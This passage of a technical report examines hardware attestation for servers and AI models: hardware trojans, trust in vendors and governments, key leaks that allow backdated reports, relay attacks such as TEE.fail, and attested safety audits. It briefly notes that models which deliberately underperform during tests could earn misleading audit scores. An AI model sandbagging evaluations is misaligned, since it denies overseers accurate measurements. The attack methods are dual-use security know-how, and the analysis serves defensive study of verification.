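Someone at the factory could also alter a chip without the designer's knowledge, a change known as a hardware trojan. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed how to make one without adding any transistors or wires. They changed the dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor conducts, in a random number generator based on one in Intel's processors. Someone who knew about the change would have only $2^{32}$ possibilities to try when guessing an output, instead of $2^{128}$. The output still passed standard tests of randomness. In a chip that signs attestation reports with ECDSA, such predictable numbers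 would expose the attestation key.

Yang, Hicks and colleagues built a working example for *A2* (2016). They added a circuit, which can be as small as one logic gate, to a simple processor and had the chip manufactured. The circuit collected a little charge each time a nearby wire switched. Once a program had switched the wire often enough to fully charge the circuit, the circuit gave that program full control of the processor. Ordinary test programs never triggered the circuit.

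Inspection can find some of these changes. Becker's team had expected dopant changes to escape optical inspection, but in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues made them visible with an electron microscope. They had to strip the chip down to a layer close to the transistors. That layer could require up to 16 times as many images as a layer of wiring.

In the most thorough public test, *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues photographed four chips with an electron microscope and compared the images with the design files. One group had made 40 small changes to the files to imitate tampering, and the other found 37 of them. The three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million circuit elements, few enough for people to check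 by hand.

These results are encouraging for a vendor that wants to check its factory. A customer who distrusts the vendor gains much less:

- Current server processors have much smaller features than the chips in the test, and the smallest of those was the hardest to check.
- Imaging destroys the chip, so the customer learns only about samples and must assume that the chips in use are the same.
- The method compares a chip with its design, which the vendor would have to supply. If the vendor put the weakness in the design, the chip and the files will match.

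### Reasons to trust the vendors

There is no public evidence that Intel or AMD has ever certified a false attestation key. The lack of evidence is less reassuring than it sounds, because a false certificate looks like a real one and verifiers rarely keep records that would expose it.

The vendors' incentives are better evidence. Intel and AMD sell these products to companies that worry about spying, and would have little to gain from deceiving one of them. If anyone proved that a vendor had done so, every customer would have a reason to leave. DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks of its false certificates becoming public, even though it was the victim of a break-in.

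A vendor that planted a weakness would also risk having researchers find it. Independent groups have found many serious flaws in Intel's and AMD's designs, but none has publicly shown that a vendor planted one.

A server's owner can forge a report with a DDRop board, without Intel's help, so for most customers the vendor is not the most likely source of a forged report. Asad and colleagues add that trusting AMD exposes a customer to far fewer potential attackers than trusting everyone with access to a cloud company's systems.

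### Governments with power over a vendor

Commercial incentives offer less protection if a government orders the compromise, because the government does not depend on the vendor's sales and may be able to require silence. The Washington Post reported in 2020 that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970. For decades, the company sold rigged machines to other governments, and more than 120 countries were customers. Some kept buying after suspicions became public in the 1990s.

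A government can also try to compel a company it doesn't own. In 2016, the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write and sign software to help unlock an iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI withdrew after finding another way in, so the courts never settled whether US law allows such an order. An order to certify a false attestation key would raise a similar question, but the public might never hear of the order.

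Intel and AMD are American companies, and in August 2025 the US government agreed to buy about 10% of Intel. Intel described the holding as passive, with no seat on its board, but a rival government may not find that reassuring. In July 2025, China's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia, another American chip company, to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

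This distrust matters most for proposals to verify international agreements on AI. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the training of AI models, and both used attestation on American chips to show what their data centres were running. China would have to consider whether the US government could obtain false certificates to hide a violation. The United States would have less reason to fear false certificates from China, but China would be running chips it distrusted in some of its most sensitive buildings. China could have both concerns without evidence that a vendor had cheated. A vendor's fear of losing customers would also reassure China less than it would in a commercial dispute, because the stakes would be much higher.

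*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that states are reluctant to restrict their own AI development without credible assurance that competitors will do the same, but that opening their facilities to inspection could reveal secrets. It proposes adding mechanisms to AI chips that would act as a trusted third party and report only whether each side was complying. Its companion, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), argues that such mechanisms could make US oversight of exported chips more transparent and multilateral. Both sides would still need to trust whoever designed and made the mechanisms.

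*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests a way to take some authority away from the vendor. The method relies on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip run only approved software. The vendor usually gives the approval, but revoking a cryptographic key might transfer this power to a verifier that the parties choose. This would stop the vendor from approving software on its own, but any weakness in the silicon would remain.

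*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a data centre that both sides trust, where inspectors would repeat parts of each other's AI computations. Both sides would need confidence that no company in the supply chain, such as Nvidia, TSMC, Micron or Intel, had introduced a weakness. The report says it is unclear what would provide that confidence and warns that the work could take years of collaboration. Open-source processors offer some precedent but are far slower than the best AI chips. The report also suggests that several layers of ordinary security around the chips might be enough, even if the chips themselves were insecure.

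## Can attestation remain checkable and credible for decades?

An international agreement on AI might last for decades, far longer than a vendor normally supports a processor. Even an honest vendor eventually closes services and stops writing patches, and verifiers then lose information that nobody else can supply. Attackers also have more time to extract a chip's keys, which can cast doubt on reports the chip signed long before.

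### What the vendor must keep supplying

To check a report under DCAP, a verifier needs several files that Intel signs. Intel (2020) gives the lifetimes of the certificates, and the documentation of Intel's certificate service describes the lists:

| File | What it tells the verifier | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Root certificate | Which root key is Intel's | Until 31 December 2049 |
| Intermediate certificates | Which keys can certify chips | About 15 years |
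| PCK certificate | That a key belongs to a real machine at a certain patch level | About 7 years |
| Certificate for signing patch lists | That a patch list comes from Intel | About 7 years |
| Patch lists | Which versions of Intel's microcode and other components are out of date | 30 days in Intel's examples |
| Revocation lists | Which certificates Intel has withdrawn | Until the update date in each list |

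The verifier can store all of these. Certificates stay accurate because they record facts that don't change, such as that Intel made a particular chip in 2026. The lists go out of date, since they cover only the flaws and stolen keys that Intel knew about when it signed them. Nobody can store a patch before someone has found the flaw it fixes, and only Intel can sign new microcode.

An operator of AMD servers can save each chip's certificate, but needs a new one from AMD's certificate server after a security update. If AMD closed that certificate server, a newly patched machine could not prove that it had the patch.

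A verifier with an expired file can reject every report that depends on it, including those from uncompromised machines. It can ignore the expiry date and accept the risk, much as CyberLink accepted unpatched machines. Or it can maintain its own list of flaws and stolen keys. A government could probably keep a list of the flaws that researchers publish, but it still could not patch them.

Intel's certificate for signing its patch lists was due to expire on 21 May 2025, seven years after Intel issued it. In *Intel SGX TCB Signing Certificate Expiry on May 21, 2025*, Kimura asked on Intel's forum whether a replacement was coming, because the attestation system at Kimura's company, Datachain, checks expiry dates strictly. A moderator replied that Intel had issued one that day, and Datachain's service carried on as before. Without the replacement, strict verifiers would have begun rejecting every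 Intel machine on 21 May, even though the machines hadn't changed.

A chip can also lose support while its certificates are still valid. It then gets no positive result under Intel's newest patch list, but the default list runs 12 months behind, so a verifier that uses the default may keep accepting an unsupported chip for up to a year. Intel removes superseded lists from its service, so anyone who expects to check a 2026 report against the 2026 list has to save that list while it is available.

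### What Intel has closed so far

Intel first shipped SGX in 2015, with its Skylake processors, according to HardenedVault's *Intel SGX deprecation review* (2022). Its history gives some idea of how long a vendor supports one attestation scheme:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Intel launches SGX |
| By January 2022 | Intel confirms that its newest processors for personal computers lack SGX |
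| 2 April 2025 | Intel closes the EPID attestation service |
| 13 May 2026 | Latest planned date for closing two older versions of the certificate interface |
| October 2026 | Intel announces the last server processor with SGX |
| End of 2026 | Intel expects to stop updating its SGX software for Windows |
| Early 2030s | Intel's planned support for SGX ends |
| 31 December 2049 | Intel's root certificate expires |

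The EPID service lasted about ten years. Intel says it closed the service because many of the chips that used it were no longer supported and newer ones work only with DCAP. Intel announced the closure in advance and limited developer access from 29 September 2024. A chip that supports only EPID can still run an enclave, but it can no longer prove this to a remote verifier through Intel.

The closure also affected old reports. The quoting enclave encrypted EPID signatures for the attestation provider, so outsiders cannot take over the checking. If someone saved a report in 2020 without submitting it to Intel, only Intel could check it now. If they submitted it and kept Intel's signed verdict, anyone with Intel's public key can still check the verdict.

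Intel has been more flexible about the interfaces through which verifiers download certificates and lists. It planned to close versions 2 and 3 on 31 October 2025, but postponed this to 30 April 2026 (Scott_R_Intel, *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*) and then to 13 May (Scott_R_Intel, *Intel® SGX PCS API versions 2 and 3*). Customers had to switch to version 4, which is a small job for a company that maintains its verifier, but a verifier left untouched for several years would have lost access to new lists. Verifiers on Windows face a larger change. Intel expects to stop updating its Windows tools for SGX and DCAP by the end of the year, while the Linux versions continue (Intel release notes, 2026).

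The biggest change is the end of SGX. On 9 October 2026, Intel announced that its upcoming Diamond Rapids server processors would be the last to support SGX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Existing platforms will have support into the early 2030s. Intel had said in an undated support article that there were "currently no plans" to drop SGX from its supported Xeon Scalable processors. That statement described Intel's plans at the time and was not a promise, so a customer who read it as a commitment for decades would have been wrong.

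Roach (2026) reports in *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo* that Diamond Rapids is due to launch in 2027. If "early 2030s" means 2030 to 2033, a customer who buys a Diamond Rapids server at launch will get three to six years of SGX support. Intel's root certificate will remain valid for at least 16 years after that support ends, so its expiry date is a poor guide to how long Intel will provide the service.

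Intel is directing customers to TDX. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Конец эпохи SGX*, notes that organisations that use SGX to check a particular component will have to redesign their systems to switch. TDX on current chips relies on an SGX enclave to sign its reports. Unless Intel keeps that part of SGX for its own use, later chips will need another way to sign, and verifiers will have to support both methods.

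### Why a stolen key casts doubt on old reports

In live attestation, the verifier sends a nonce and the machine must answer immediately. An archived report is a saved file that someone may check years later, for example to see whether a data centre kept to an agreement in 2028. That person can't send a nonce to the machine as it was in 2028.

Ordinary verification software compares each expiry date with today's date, so it will reject an old report. A verifier can instead check the report as of its claimed signing date, using the certificates and lists from that time, but this works only while the attestation key is secret. Anyone who obtains the key can sign a report today that appears to come from any date when the key was current.

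Suppose an operator secretly runs an altered program in 2028, and in 2031 an inspector asks for the 2028 reports. The operator extracts the server's key and signs a report containing the approved program's measurement and the 2028 firmware versions. The operator adds the real certificates and patch lists from 2028, which anyone could have saved, and the report passes all the checks.

The nonce helps only the verifier who chose it, because only that verifier knows that it was random and when it was sent. Anyone else reading the file in 2031 sees a number that the operator could have copied or made up. So once a key has leaked, an archived report signed with it is no longer good evidence by itself, even if the report is genuine.

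How far the damage spreads depends on which key leaked. A leaked PCK affects one Intel machine. The root secret of a Milan processor lets whoever holds it backdate reports for every firmware version of that chip. A leaked vendor root key would put in doubt every archived report that depends on it for verification.

### What a timestamp can prove

An archive can protect a report by getting an independent timestamp before the key leaks. It hashes the report together with the certificates and lists needed to check it, then sends the hash to a timestamping service. The service signs the hash and the current date without receiving the report. One timestamp can cover thousands of reports if the archive hashes them together. Alternatively, the archive can publish the hash in several places where nobody could later replace every copy.

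Anyone who reads the report later can recompute the hash and confirm that the file existed on that date. If the nonce came from a public source that nobody could have predicted, such as a published series of random numbers, the reader also knows that the machine signed the report after the nonce appeared. The report is safe from backdating if

$$t_{\text{nonce}} < t_{\text{signature}} < t_{\text{timestamp}} < t_{\text{leak}}.$$

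The last comparison is the hardest to establish, because $t_{\text{leak}}$ is the first time anyone obtained the key, which may be long before the attack became public. Researchers told Intel about ÆPIC Leak 247 days before they published it, and someone else may have found it earlier. A timestamp from March 2022 predates the publication but not the discovery. A cautious reader would leave a wide margin, perhaps several years, between the timestamp and the first public report of a break.

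Ermolov's work on Intel's fuse keys makes the date of a leak even harder to define. In August 2024 he had the keys from a Gemini Lake chip, but only in encrypted form. In April 2026, Intel (2026) announced that a researcher claimed to have identified the global wrapping key, which decrypts them. The announcement covers only SGX on Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh, including products that no longer receive basic support. If the claim is right, an encrypted key that someone copied in 2024 became usable later without further access to the chip, and the leak dates from when one person first had both the encrypted key and the wrapping key.

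A timestamp shows when a report existed, not whether it is true. An attacker could have used a DDRop board to change the measurement before the chip signed it, or the vendor could have certified a chip that did not exist. If the archive failed to protect a report in time, adding a timestamp later does not fix this, because a timestamp from 2031 proves only that the file existed in 2031.

An operator can also choose what to archive. It could run the approved program for a few minutes, obtain a genuine report and timestamp, and then load a different program. Requiring reports at unpredictable times would make gaps visible but would not show what happened between reports.

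Timestamps can also become unreliable, because the timestamping service's signing key could leak or its signature scheme could become weak. The usual remedy is to use several services and to timestamp the whole collection again with newer cryptography while the old cryptography is still secure. The archive must also keep the approved software, its source code and the tools that built it, because a reader in 2046 who has only the measurement can confirm that the machine reported a certain 384-bit number but not what the program did.

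### The chance of a break over time

Let $p$ be the chance that someone breaks a given attestation system in any one year. If the years are independent, the chance of no break in $n$ years is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

The values of $p$ below are illustrations, not estimates:

| Yearly chance of a break | No break in 10 years | No break in 20 years | No break in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 74% |
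| 10% | 35% | 12% | 4% |
| 30% | 3% | 0.08% | 0.002% |

For a 90% chance of going 30 years without a break, the yearly chance of a break would have to be about 0.35%, or roughly one break in 285 years.

This calculation suits cases where a single break does lasting damage, such as archived reports without timestamps or confidential data that must stay secret for the whole period. It also suits a chip that the vendor no longer patches.

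Live attestation can recover. If the vendor repairs each break and verifiers then reject unpatched machines, what matters is how often breaks occur and how long each one stays open. With a break every two years that stays open for six months, the share of time during which attackers could deceive a verifier is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ \text{break per year} \times \tfrac{1}{2}\ \text{year} = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

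Over ten years, that is two and a half years of exposure, assuming that breaks never overlap. If breaks came at random, some would overlap, and the share of time exposed would fall from 25% to 22%.

If a verifier's operators know when a break is open, they can refuse reports for those six months and accept them again afterwards, but they have no attestation in the meantime. If they learn of the break only when it is published, they will already have accepted reports they should have doubted.

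### How the record compares

These are the main published attacks that extracted attestation keys, forged reports or exposed enough protected data to make that possible:

| Year | Intel SGX and TDX | AMD SEV |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Foreshadow | – |
| 2019 | SgxPectre | Firmware flaws on Naples |
| 2020 | SGAxe | – |
| 2021 | – | Voltage glitching |
| 2022 | ÆPIC Leak | – |
| 2023 | Downfall | – |
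| 2024 | – | BadRAM |
| 2025 | WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail | Battering RAM |
| 2026 | DDRop | BadFuse, Fabricked and Mior |

Intel has an entry in seven of these nine years and AMD in five. Even counting from SGX's launch in 2015, Intel has an entry in seven of 12 years (58%), nearly twice the highest rate in the calculation. At that rate, the chance of going ten years with no break would be about 1 in 6,000.

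The count is crude, because the attacks affected different chips and required very different access. A verifier that could be sure nobody had tampered with the hardware could ignore Intel's entries for 2025 and 2026, since those attacks need an interposer. Intel's count would then be 5 years in 12, or 42%. AMD's entries for 2026 would still count, because BadFuse, Fabricked and Mior need only software.

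Six months is a reasonable estimate of how long a break stays open, but not a cautious one. Intel's first recovery from ÆPIC Leak took 359 days from the private report. A similar break every two years would leave verifiers exposed about half the time. A verifier that relied on Intel's default list would also be exposed at least half the time.

Recoveries have recently come more often than once every two years. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists five between February 2024 and February 2026, an average of one every six months. Not every recovery follows an attack that could let someone forge a report. With a 12-month delay, however, the default list falls several recoveries behind. From 10 February to 13 May 2026, the newest list was number 21 and the default was still number 18.

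The calculation also assumes that a fix exists. Intel and AMD plan none for some interposer attacks, so affected chips will stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use. A verifier that accepts machines from unguarded places can avoid this exposure only by refusing those chips.

### Why past rates may mislead

The number of published breaks depends partly on how many people are looking for them. Researchers prefer to study current products, so they may publish fewer attacks on SGX after Intel drops it. A verifier should not take such a decline as evidence that old chips have become safer.

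A flaw is also usually much older than its publication. Downfall became public in 2023 but affected processors going back to 2015. For eight years, no list of known flaws included it, and an attacker who knew about it could have used it. Publication dates show how often outsiders learn of breaks, but attackers may find them more or less often.

Breaks are not independent either, because one discovery often leads to several related attacks, as happened after Meltdown and Spectre. Bad years therefore come in groups, and quiet periods can last longer than the formula suggests. Uncertainty about the rate also makes a long quiet period more likely. If $p$ is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the chance of no break in ten years is the average of 35% and 3%, or 19%. A fixed rate of 20% would give 11%.

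New hardware may remove whole classes of attack. Intel's later chips were immune to Foreshadow, and restoring freshness to memory encryption would prevent attacks such as DDRop. But newer hardware has not always helped. Chuang and colleagues published TEE.fail, an attack on DDR5 memory, in the same month that WireTap appeared for DDR4. The equipment for such attacks had also become so cheap that older estimates of who could afford them were badly out of date.

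AI could change the rate in either direction. AI models increasingly help find flaws, and both vendors and attackers can use them. A vendor that uses them to search a design before manufacture may sell chips with fewer flaws. For chips already in use, faster discovery helps defenders only where a patch is possible. It can also lead someone to find a permanent flaw sooner, such as the one in Milan's BootROM, and this risk lasts longest for chips that must stay trustworthy for decades. The record since 2018 comes mostly from human researchers, who had to spend months on a single attack, so it may understate the future rate.

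Advances in mathematics could cause a different kind of break. Intel's certificates, including the root certificate that lasts until 2049, use ECDSA with 256-bit keys. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate the private root key from the public one, and its owner could then certify chips that don't exist. Intel plans to update TDX with post-quantum cryptography, which should resist such computers. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name any algorithms, so outsiders can't tell from the statement whether attestation is affected.

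If ECDSA were broken, every archived report that relied on it would become easy to forge, and so would timestamps that used it. If an archive had already published a report's hash widely, that hash would still show that the report was older than the break, as long as the hash function remained secure.

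## What does attestation show about a running AI model?

Confidential virtual machines at first protected only programs on a computer's main processor, but large AI models run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs). NVIDIA extended TEEs to its GPUs with its Hopper generation of chips. A verifier who wants to know which model a server is running must therefore check chips from two vendors. The verifier also needs a hash of the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), which only software can supply.

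### From the weights to the report

Suppose a developer runs a model on a server with an Intel processor and eight GPUs from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. The model is too large for one GPU, so each GPU holds an eighth of the weights. The program that loads the model and answers requests is open source. The weights $W$ are secret, but the developer has published their hash, $h_W = H(W)$. A verifier can check the server in seven steps:

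1. The hypervisor starts a confidential virtual machine, and the TDX module measures it. NVIDIA's *Configuring Multi-GPU Passthrough Support* requires the operator to give this one virtual machine all the GPUs in the server, along with the switches that connect them.
2. Each GPU starts up. Built-in hardware checks that NVIDIA signed the GPU's firmware, then blocks changes to the firmware until the next reset, as Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe.
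3. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, performs a Diffie–Hellman key exchange with each GPU. The driver and the GPU now share a secret session key.
4. Each GPU signs a report on its firmware and configuration. It uses a private key that NVIDIA fused into the chip at manufacture and that, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, no software can read.
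5. The processor issues its own report on the virtual machine. If all nine reports pass, the developer's key server sends the virtual machine the key that decrypts the weights.
6. The server program decrypts the weights, hashes them and stops if the result differs from $h_W$. Otherwise it divides them among the GPUs.
7. The processor issues a second report, which includes the hash of the weights.

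The server program can tie all the evidence together by putting one combined hash in the data field of the second report:

$$d = H(n \,\|\, X \,\|\, h_W \,\|\, G_1 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, G_8)$$

Here $n$ is the verifier's nonce, $X$ is the public key for the encrypted connection, and $G_1$ to $G_8$ are the GPUs' reports.

The server program calculates $h_W$, the hash of the weights, not the processor or the GPUs. A GPU's report covers its own firmware and configuration, so it would look the same for any model. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains that the verifier trusts the hash because it trusts the program that calculated it. Someone therefore has to read that program's source code carefully. If the program hashed the weights file on disk and then read the file again to load it, the operator could swap the file in between.

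The chain depends on these keys:

| Part of the chain | Key | Who is responsible for it |
|---|---|---|
| The virtual machine's memory | Memory encryption key in the processor | Intel |
| The processor's reports | Attestation key in the quoting enclave, which the PCK certifies | Intel |
| GPU firmware | Firmware signing key | NVIDIA |
| The eight GPU reports | One fused key in each GPU | NVIDIA |
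| Traffic between processor and GPUs | One or more session keys for each GPU | NVIDIA's driver and firmware |
| Traffic between GPUs | Link encryption keys | NVIDIA |
| The stored weights | Decryption key | The developer |
| The user's connection | Temporary keys | The server program |

Intel and NVIDIA also offer services that check attestation evidence. NVIDIA's service checks the GPU and processor evidence together, and Intel (2026) describes a similar combined check in its Trust Authority service. A verifier who uses either service relies on a vendor to judge its own chips.

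A server can fail attestation even if nobody has tampered with it. NVIDIA's GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty part of their memory, which changes their measurements. Older drivers did not recognise the change, so genuine GPUs failed attestation, according to an NVIDIA advisory. An inspector who treated every failure as evidence of cheating could accuse an honest operator.

### The links between the chips

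Traffic between the processor and a GPU is better protected than server memory. The driver encrypts each message with a number that changes every time, so the same data never produces the same ciphertext twice under one key. Each message also carries an authentication code, and the receiver rejects any message that an attacker has altered or re-sent. Server memory lacks both protections, which is why TEE.fail and DDRop work against it.

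Traffic between GPUs travels over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection. NVIDIA (2025) states in its release notes that this traffic is unencrypted on Hopper servers that give eight GPUs to one virtual machine. A reply on the company's forum, in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirms that a physical attacker could compromise the traffic, but notes that equipment for decoding NVLink may be hard to get.

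Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink in hardware, but in August 2025 NVIDIA's software still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine. A user in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, later confirmed that eight worked with a newer driver. In NVIDIA's tests of a model with 397 billion parameters, the protection reduced output speed by 1% to 7.5%.

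Outsiders have found the GPU side hard to examine. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece the design together from scattered sources because NVIDIA publishes no full specification. A later security study, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but not the data that organises the command queue. The study calls the technology a major step forward but says closed components still hinder analysis. The small number of published attacks on NVIDIA's GPU attestation is therefore weak evidence that it is secure.

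### How TEE.fail passed GPU attestation

TEE.fail defeated this chain without attacking a GPU. The researchers had already extracted a PCK from an Intel server by recording its memory traffic, so they could forge a TDX report for a virtual machine that did not exist. As evidence of a protected GPU, they used a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer.

Chuang and colleagues tried this on two applications built with dstack, Phala's toolkit. One hosted Jupyter notebooks (documents that contain runnable code), and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection. A user of the second application would have believed that a protected GPU was handling their private conversations. Goodin reports that the researchers did not need to own a GPU.

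The attack worked because a GPU's report does not identify the virtual machine using the GPU. Normally the processor's report compensates by showing that approved software is running, and that software collects reports only from GPUs it has exchanged keys with. If an attacker can forge the processor's report, nothing shows where the GPU reports came from, and the attacker can use them in a relay attack.

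NVIDIA could make each GPU include in its report a hash of its key exchange with the driver. That would stop an attacker from using a report made for somebody else's driver. But an attacker who has GPUs could connect them to a driver on an unprotected computer, collect genuine GPU reports and add a forged processor report. The GPUs would encrypt their traffic correctly, but the attacker would hold the session keys. A GPU cannot check whether the software at the other end of the link is safe, so the verifier has to rely on the processor's report for that.

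NVIDIA replied that physical security, combined with controls such as Intel's TDX, reduces the risk to GPUs. TEE.fail had defeated TDX's controls, which leaves only physical security against this attack. NVIDIA's white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur, updated two months earlier, is inconsistent about physical attacks. One of its goals is that interposers on memory buses "cannot leak data or code", and it includes "basic physical attacks" among the threats the product covers. But it excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and defines neither term, so readers cannot tell whether the product is meant to cover TEE.fail.

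Newer hardware improves the link between the processor and the GPU more than it improves the processor. If the processor supports it, a Blackwell GPU can exchange data with a confidential virtual machine directly over an encrypted link instead of through shared memory. This makes the connection faster and extends the TEE to the GPU, but it does not change how the processor encrypts its own memory. NVIDIA's documentation now covers confidential computing on NVIDIA's own processors. A server that used one would no longer depend on Intel's keys, but it would depend on NVIDIA for every hardware report. It would resist TEE.fail only if its memory encryption did not produce repeated ciphertexts.

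### What a valid chain leaves open

If every key is safe and every part works, the verifier can conclude that this code loaded these weights on this server before the processor signed the report. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe a stronger guarantee that a trusted computer can offer:

$$\text{Output} = \text{Program}(\text{Input}).$$

To tell from attestation what a running AI model computed, the verifier has to know everything that counts as the program and the input. The hash of the weights covers only part of that.

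A model's behaviour also depends on the instructions the operator adds before each user's message, so the same model can give neutral advice on one server and recommend the operator's products on another. The operator may also change how randomly the model picks its words, which tools it can use, or which filters check its answers. The operator can also load an adapter, a small set of extra weights that alters the model's behaviour, without changing the main file. The server program could add hashes of the instructions, settings and adapter to the report, but operators often change these parts of the setup and may want to keep them private. If the model uses a web search, attestation can at most show which site the information came from, and Allen and colleagues point out that this does not make the information true.

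The weights may also change after loading. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, though its release notes recommend repeating it. A repeated report helps detect a change only if the server program hashes the weights again, this time from GPU memory.

Errors in GPU memory are one way the weights could change. In August, OSG (2026), a US research computing network, warned its members about GPUThor, an attack that flips bits in GPU memory by reading it in certain patterns. GPU memory has error correction, but GPUThor causes too many errors for it to repair. The attacker has to run a program on the GPU. In the eight-GPU example, one virtual machine has all the GPUs to itself, so an outsider would first need to run code inside that virtual machine. A service that runs customers' programs beside the model would be more exposed.

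A user also needs to know that the answer came from the attested copy. An operator could keep an attested server running for inspectors while an altered model on another machine answers the public. If the user's encrypted connection ends inside the measured server program, the user is talking to that program. Many websites instead end the connection at a separate machine that forwards requests, and the attestation report doesn't show where that machine sent them.

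An attestation report cannot rule out that an altered copy of the model is running elsewhere. Attestation provides evidence only about the machines that take part in it, so an operator with 1,000 servers could attest one and run an altered copy on the others. To rule out other copies, a verifier would have to account for all the operator's computing power by some other means.

### Private AI services

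Some companies already sell AI services in which attestation is meant to keep users' data private, even from the company. *Security Model*, by the Canadian AI developer Cohere, describes one such service. It is supposed to withstand a malicious hypervisor, an attacker on the network, and insiders at Cohere or its cloud provider who try to read data in use. The user's software checks an attestation report before it connects, and refuses to connect if the operator has replaced the code.

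Cohere lists side channels and attacks that need "deep physical access to the hardware" as residual risks, which is more candid than much of the industry's marketing. But these risks overlap with the threat from insiders, because a privileged insider at a cloud provider may be able to install an interposer on the server. Cohere's users are much less protected from an insider with access to the building than from one with only an administrator's password.

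Chutes, which sells access to GPUs, describes a different problem in *I built an open source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute*. It says some rival services produce a valid report from the processor while the GPU stays outside the protected area. Whoever controls the host can then read the weights and the user's data in GPU memory. Chutes has a commercial reason to criticise its rivals, but it is right that the processor's report by itself doesn't show that a GPU is protected.

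Other companies have described physical protection less carefully. Goodin found that an Anthropic post on using TEEs for private chats said the enclave "includes protections against physical attacks". Meta, which uses SEV-SNP for AI features in WhatsApp, told Goodin that it had added protections to stop TEE.fail attackers from impersonating its servers, but did not dispute that TEE.fail could take secrets from the AMD chip.

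These services mainly promise confidentiality. A user who wants to know whether the model is unaltered needs a further guarantee, because a service can keep conversations secret and still change the model.

### Attested audits

A hash does not show whether a model is safe, even when the verifier knows exactly which weights are running. Researchers have proposed running safety tests inside a TEE and attaching the results to the hash. This would hide the developer's weights from the auditor and the auditor's questions from the developer, who might otherwise train the model to answer them.

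Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype. The developer and the auditor each send encrypted files to a TEE, which runs the tests and publishes a signed statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the score. Later, a TEE that serves the model to the public checks that the weights have the same hash. With each answer, the user gets a report covering

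$$H(M) \,\|\, p \,\|\, x \,\|\, R$$

where $M$ is the model, $p$ the user's prompt, $x$ the answer and $R$ the audit score. This closes one of the gaps above, because the user can show that the audited model gave this particular answer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a user could take such a report to a regulator. They also suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use one in court to prove which model was driving.

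The prototype ran a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These had no GPU, so the team compressed the model to fit:

| | In the enclave, compressed | On an unprotected GPU, uncompressed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second | 202 tokens per second |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
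| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |

Running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on the GPU, mostly because the model ran on an ordinary processor. The enclave itself only about doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect protected GPUs to reduce the total to perhaps five times the GPU cost.

The drop in correct answers is a more lasting concern. The design lets a developer audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed model came from the full one. The two can still behave differently, so a regulator would need evidence that a safety score for one also holds for the other. Models that deliberately underperform during tests, which Schnabl and colleagues mention as a known problem, could also get a misleading score inside a perfectly secure TEE.

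The security analysis is also out of date. It relies on memory encryption to keep out physical attackers, but TEE.fail broke that assumption on Intel and AMD servers four months later. Nitro Enclaves also depend on Amazon's hypervisor, as Imamura notes, so the prototype's users have to trust Amazon as both the cloud provider and the hardware vendor.

Imamura extends the idea to secret programs as well as secret weights. A TEE runs an audit and signs a statement containing the hash of the audited file, the audit's settings and the verdict. Anyone who later sees the same hash in an attestation report can look up the verdict. For a model, the verdict could be its score on a test of resistance to malicious instructions. Imamura's prototype ran a much simpler audit inside an SGX enclave, scanning Python code for security flaws.

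Both designs let developers choose which results to show. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing an audit that uses random questions. A developer who runs the audit 20 times has an 88% chance of passing at least once. Every run would produce a genuine statement, but the developer could publish a pass and withhold the rest. To address this, Imamura proposes that verifiers specify which audits they require. Verifiers would also need to limit the number of attempts or require developers to publish every result.

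Audit statements can also become invalid. If the vendor retires the patch level of the machine that ran the audit, verifiers will reject the statement, and the developer must run the audit again on an updated machine. Repeating a long safety test of a large model could be expensive.

### When the model's owner is the adversary

The same hardware can serve three arrangements, which differ in who wants evidence and who has the server:

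| Arrangement | Who wants evidence | Who holds the hardware | What a successful attack gives the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private AI service | The user | The operator or its cloud company | Users' conversations, or the ability to swap the model |
| An AI developer's model on a customer's server | The developer | The customer | The model's weights |
| An outside check on an AI developer | A regulator or another country | The developer or its cloud company | False evidence about which model is running |

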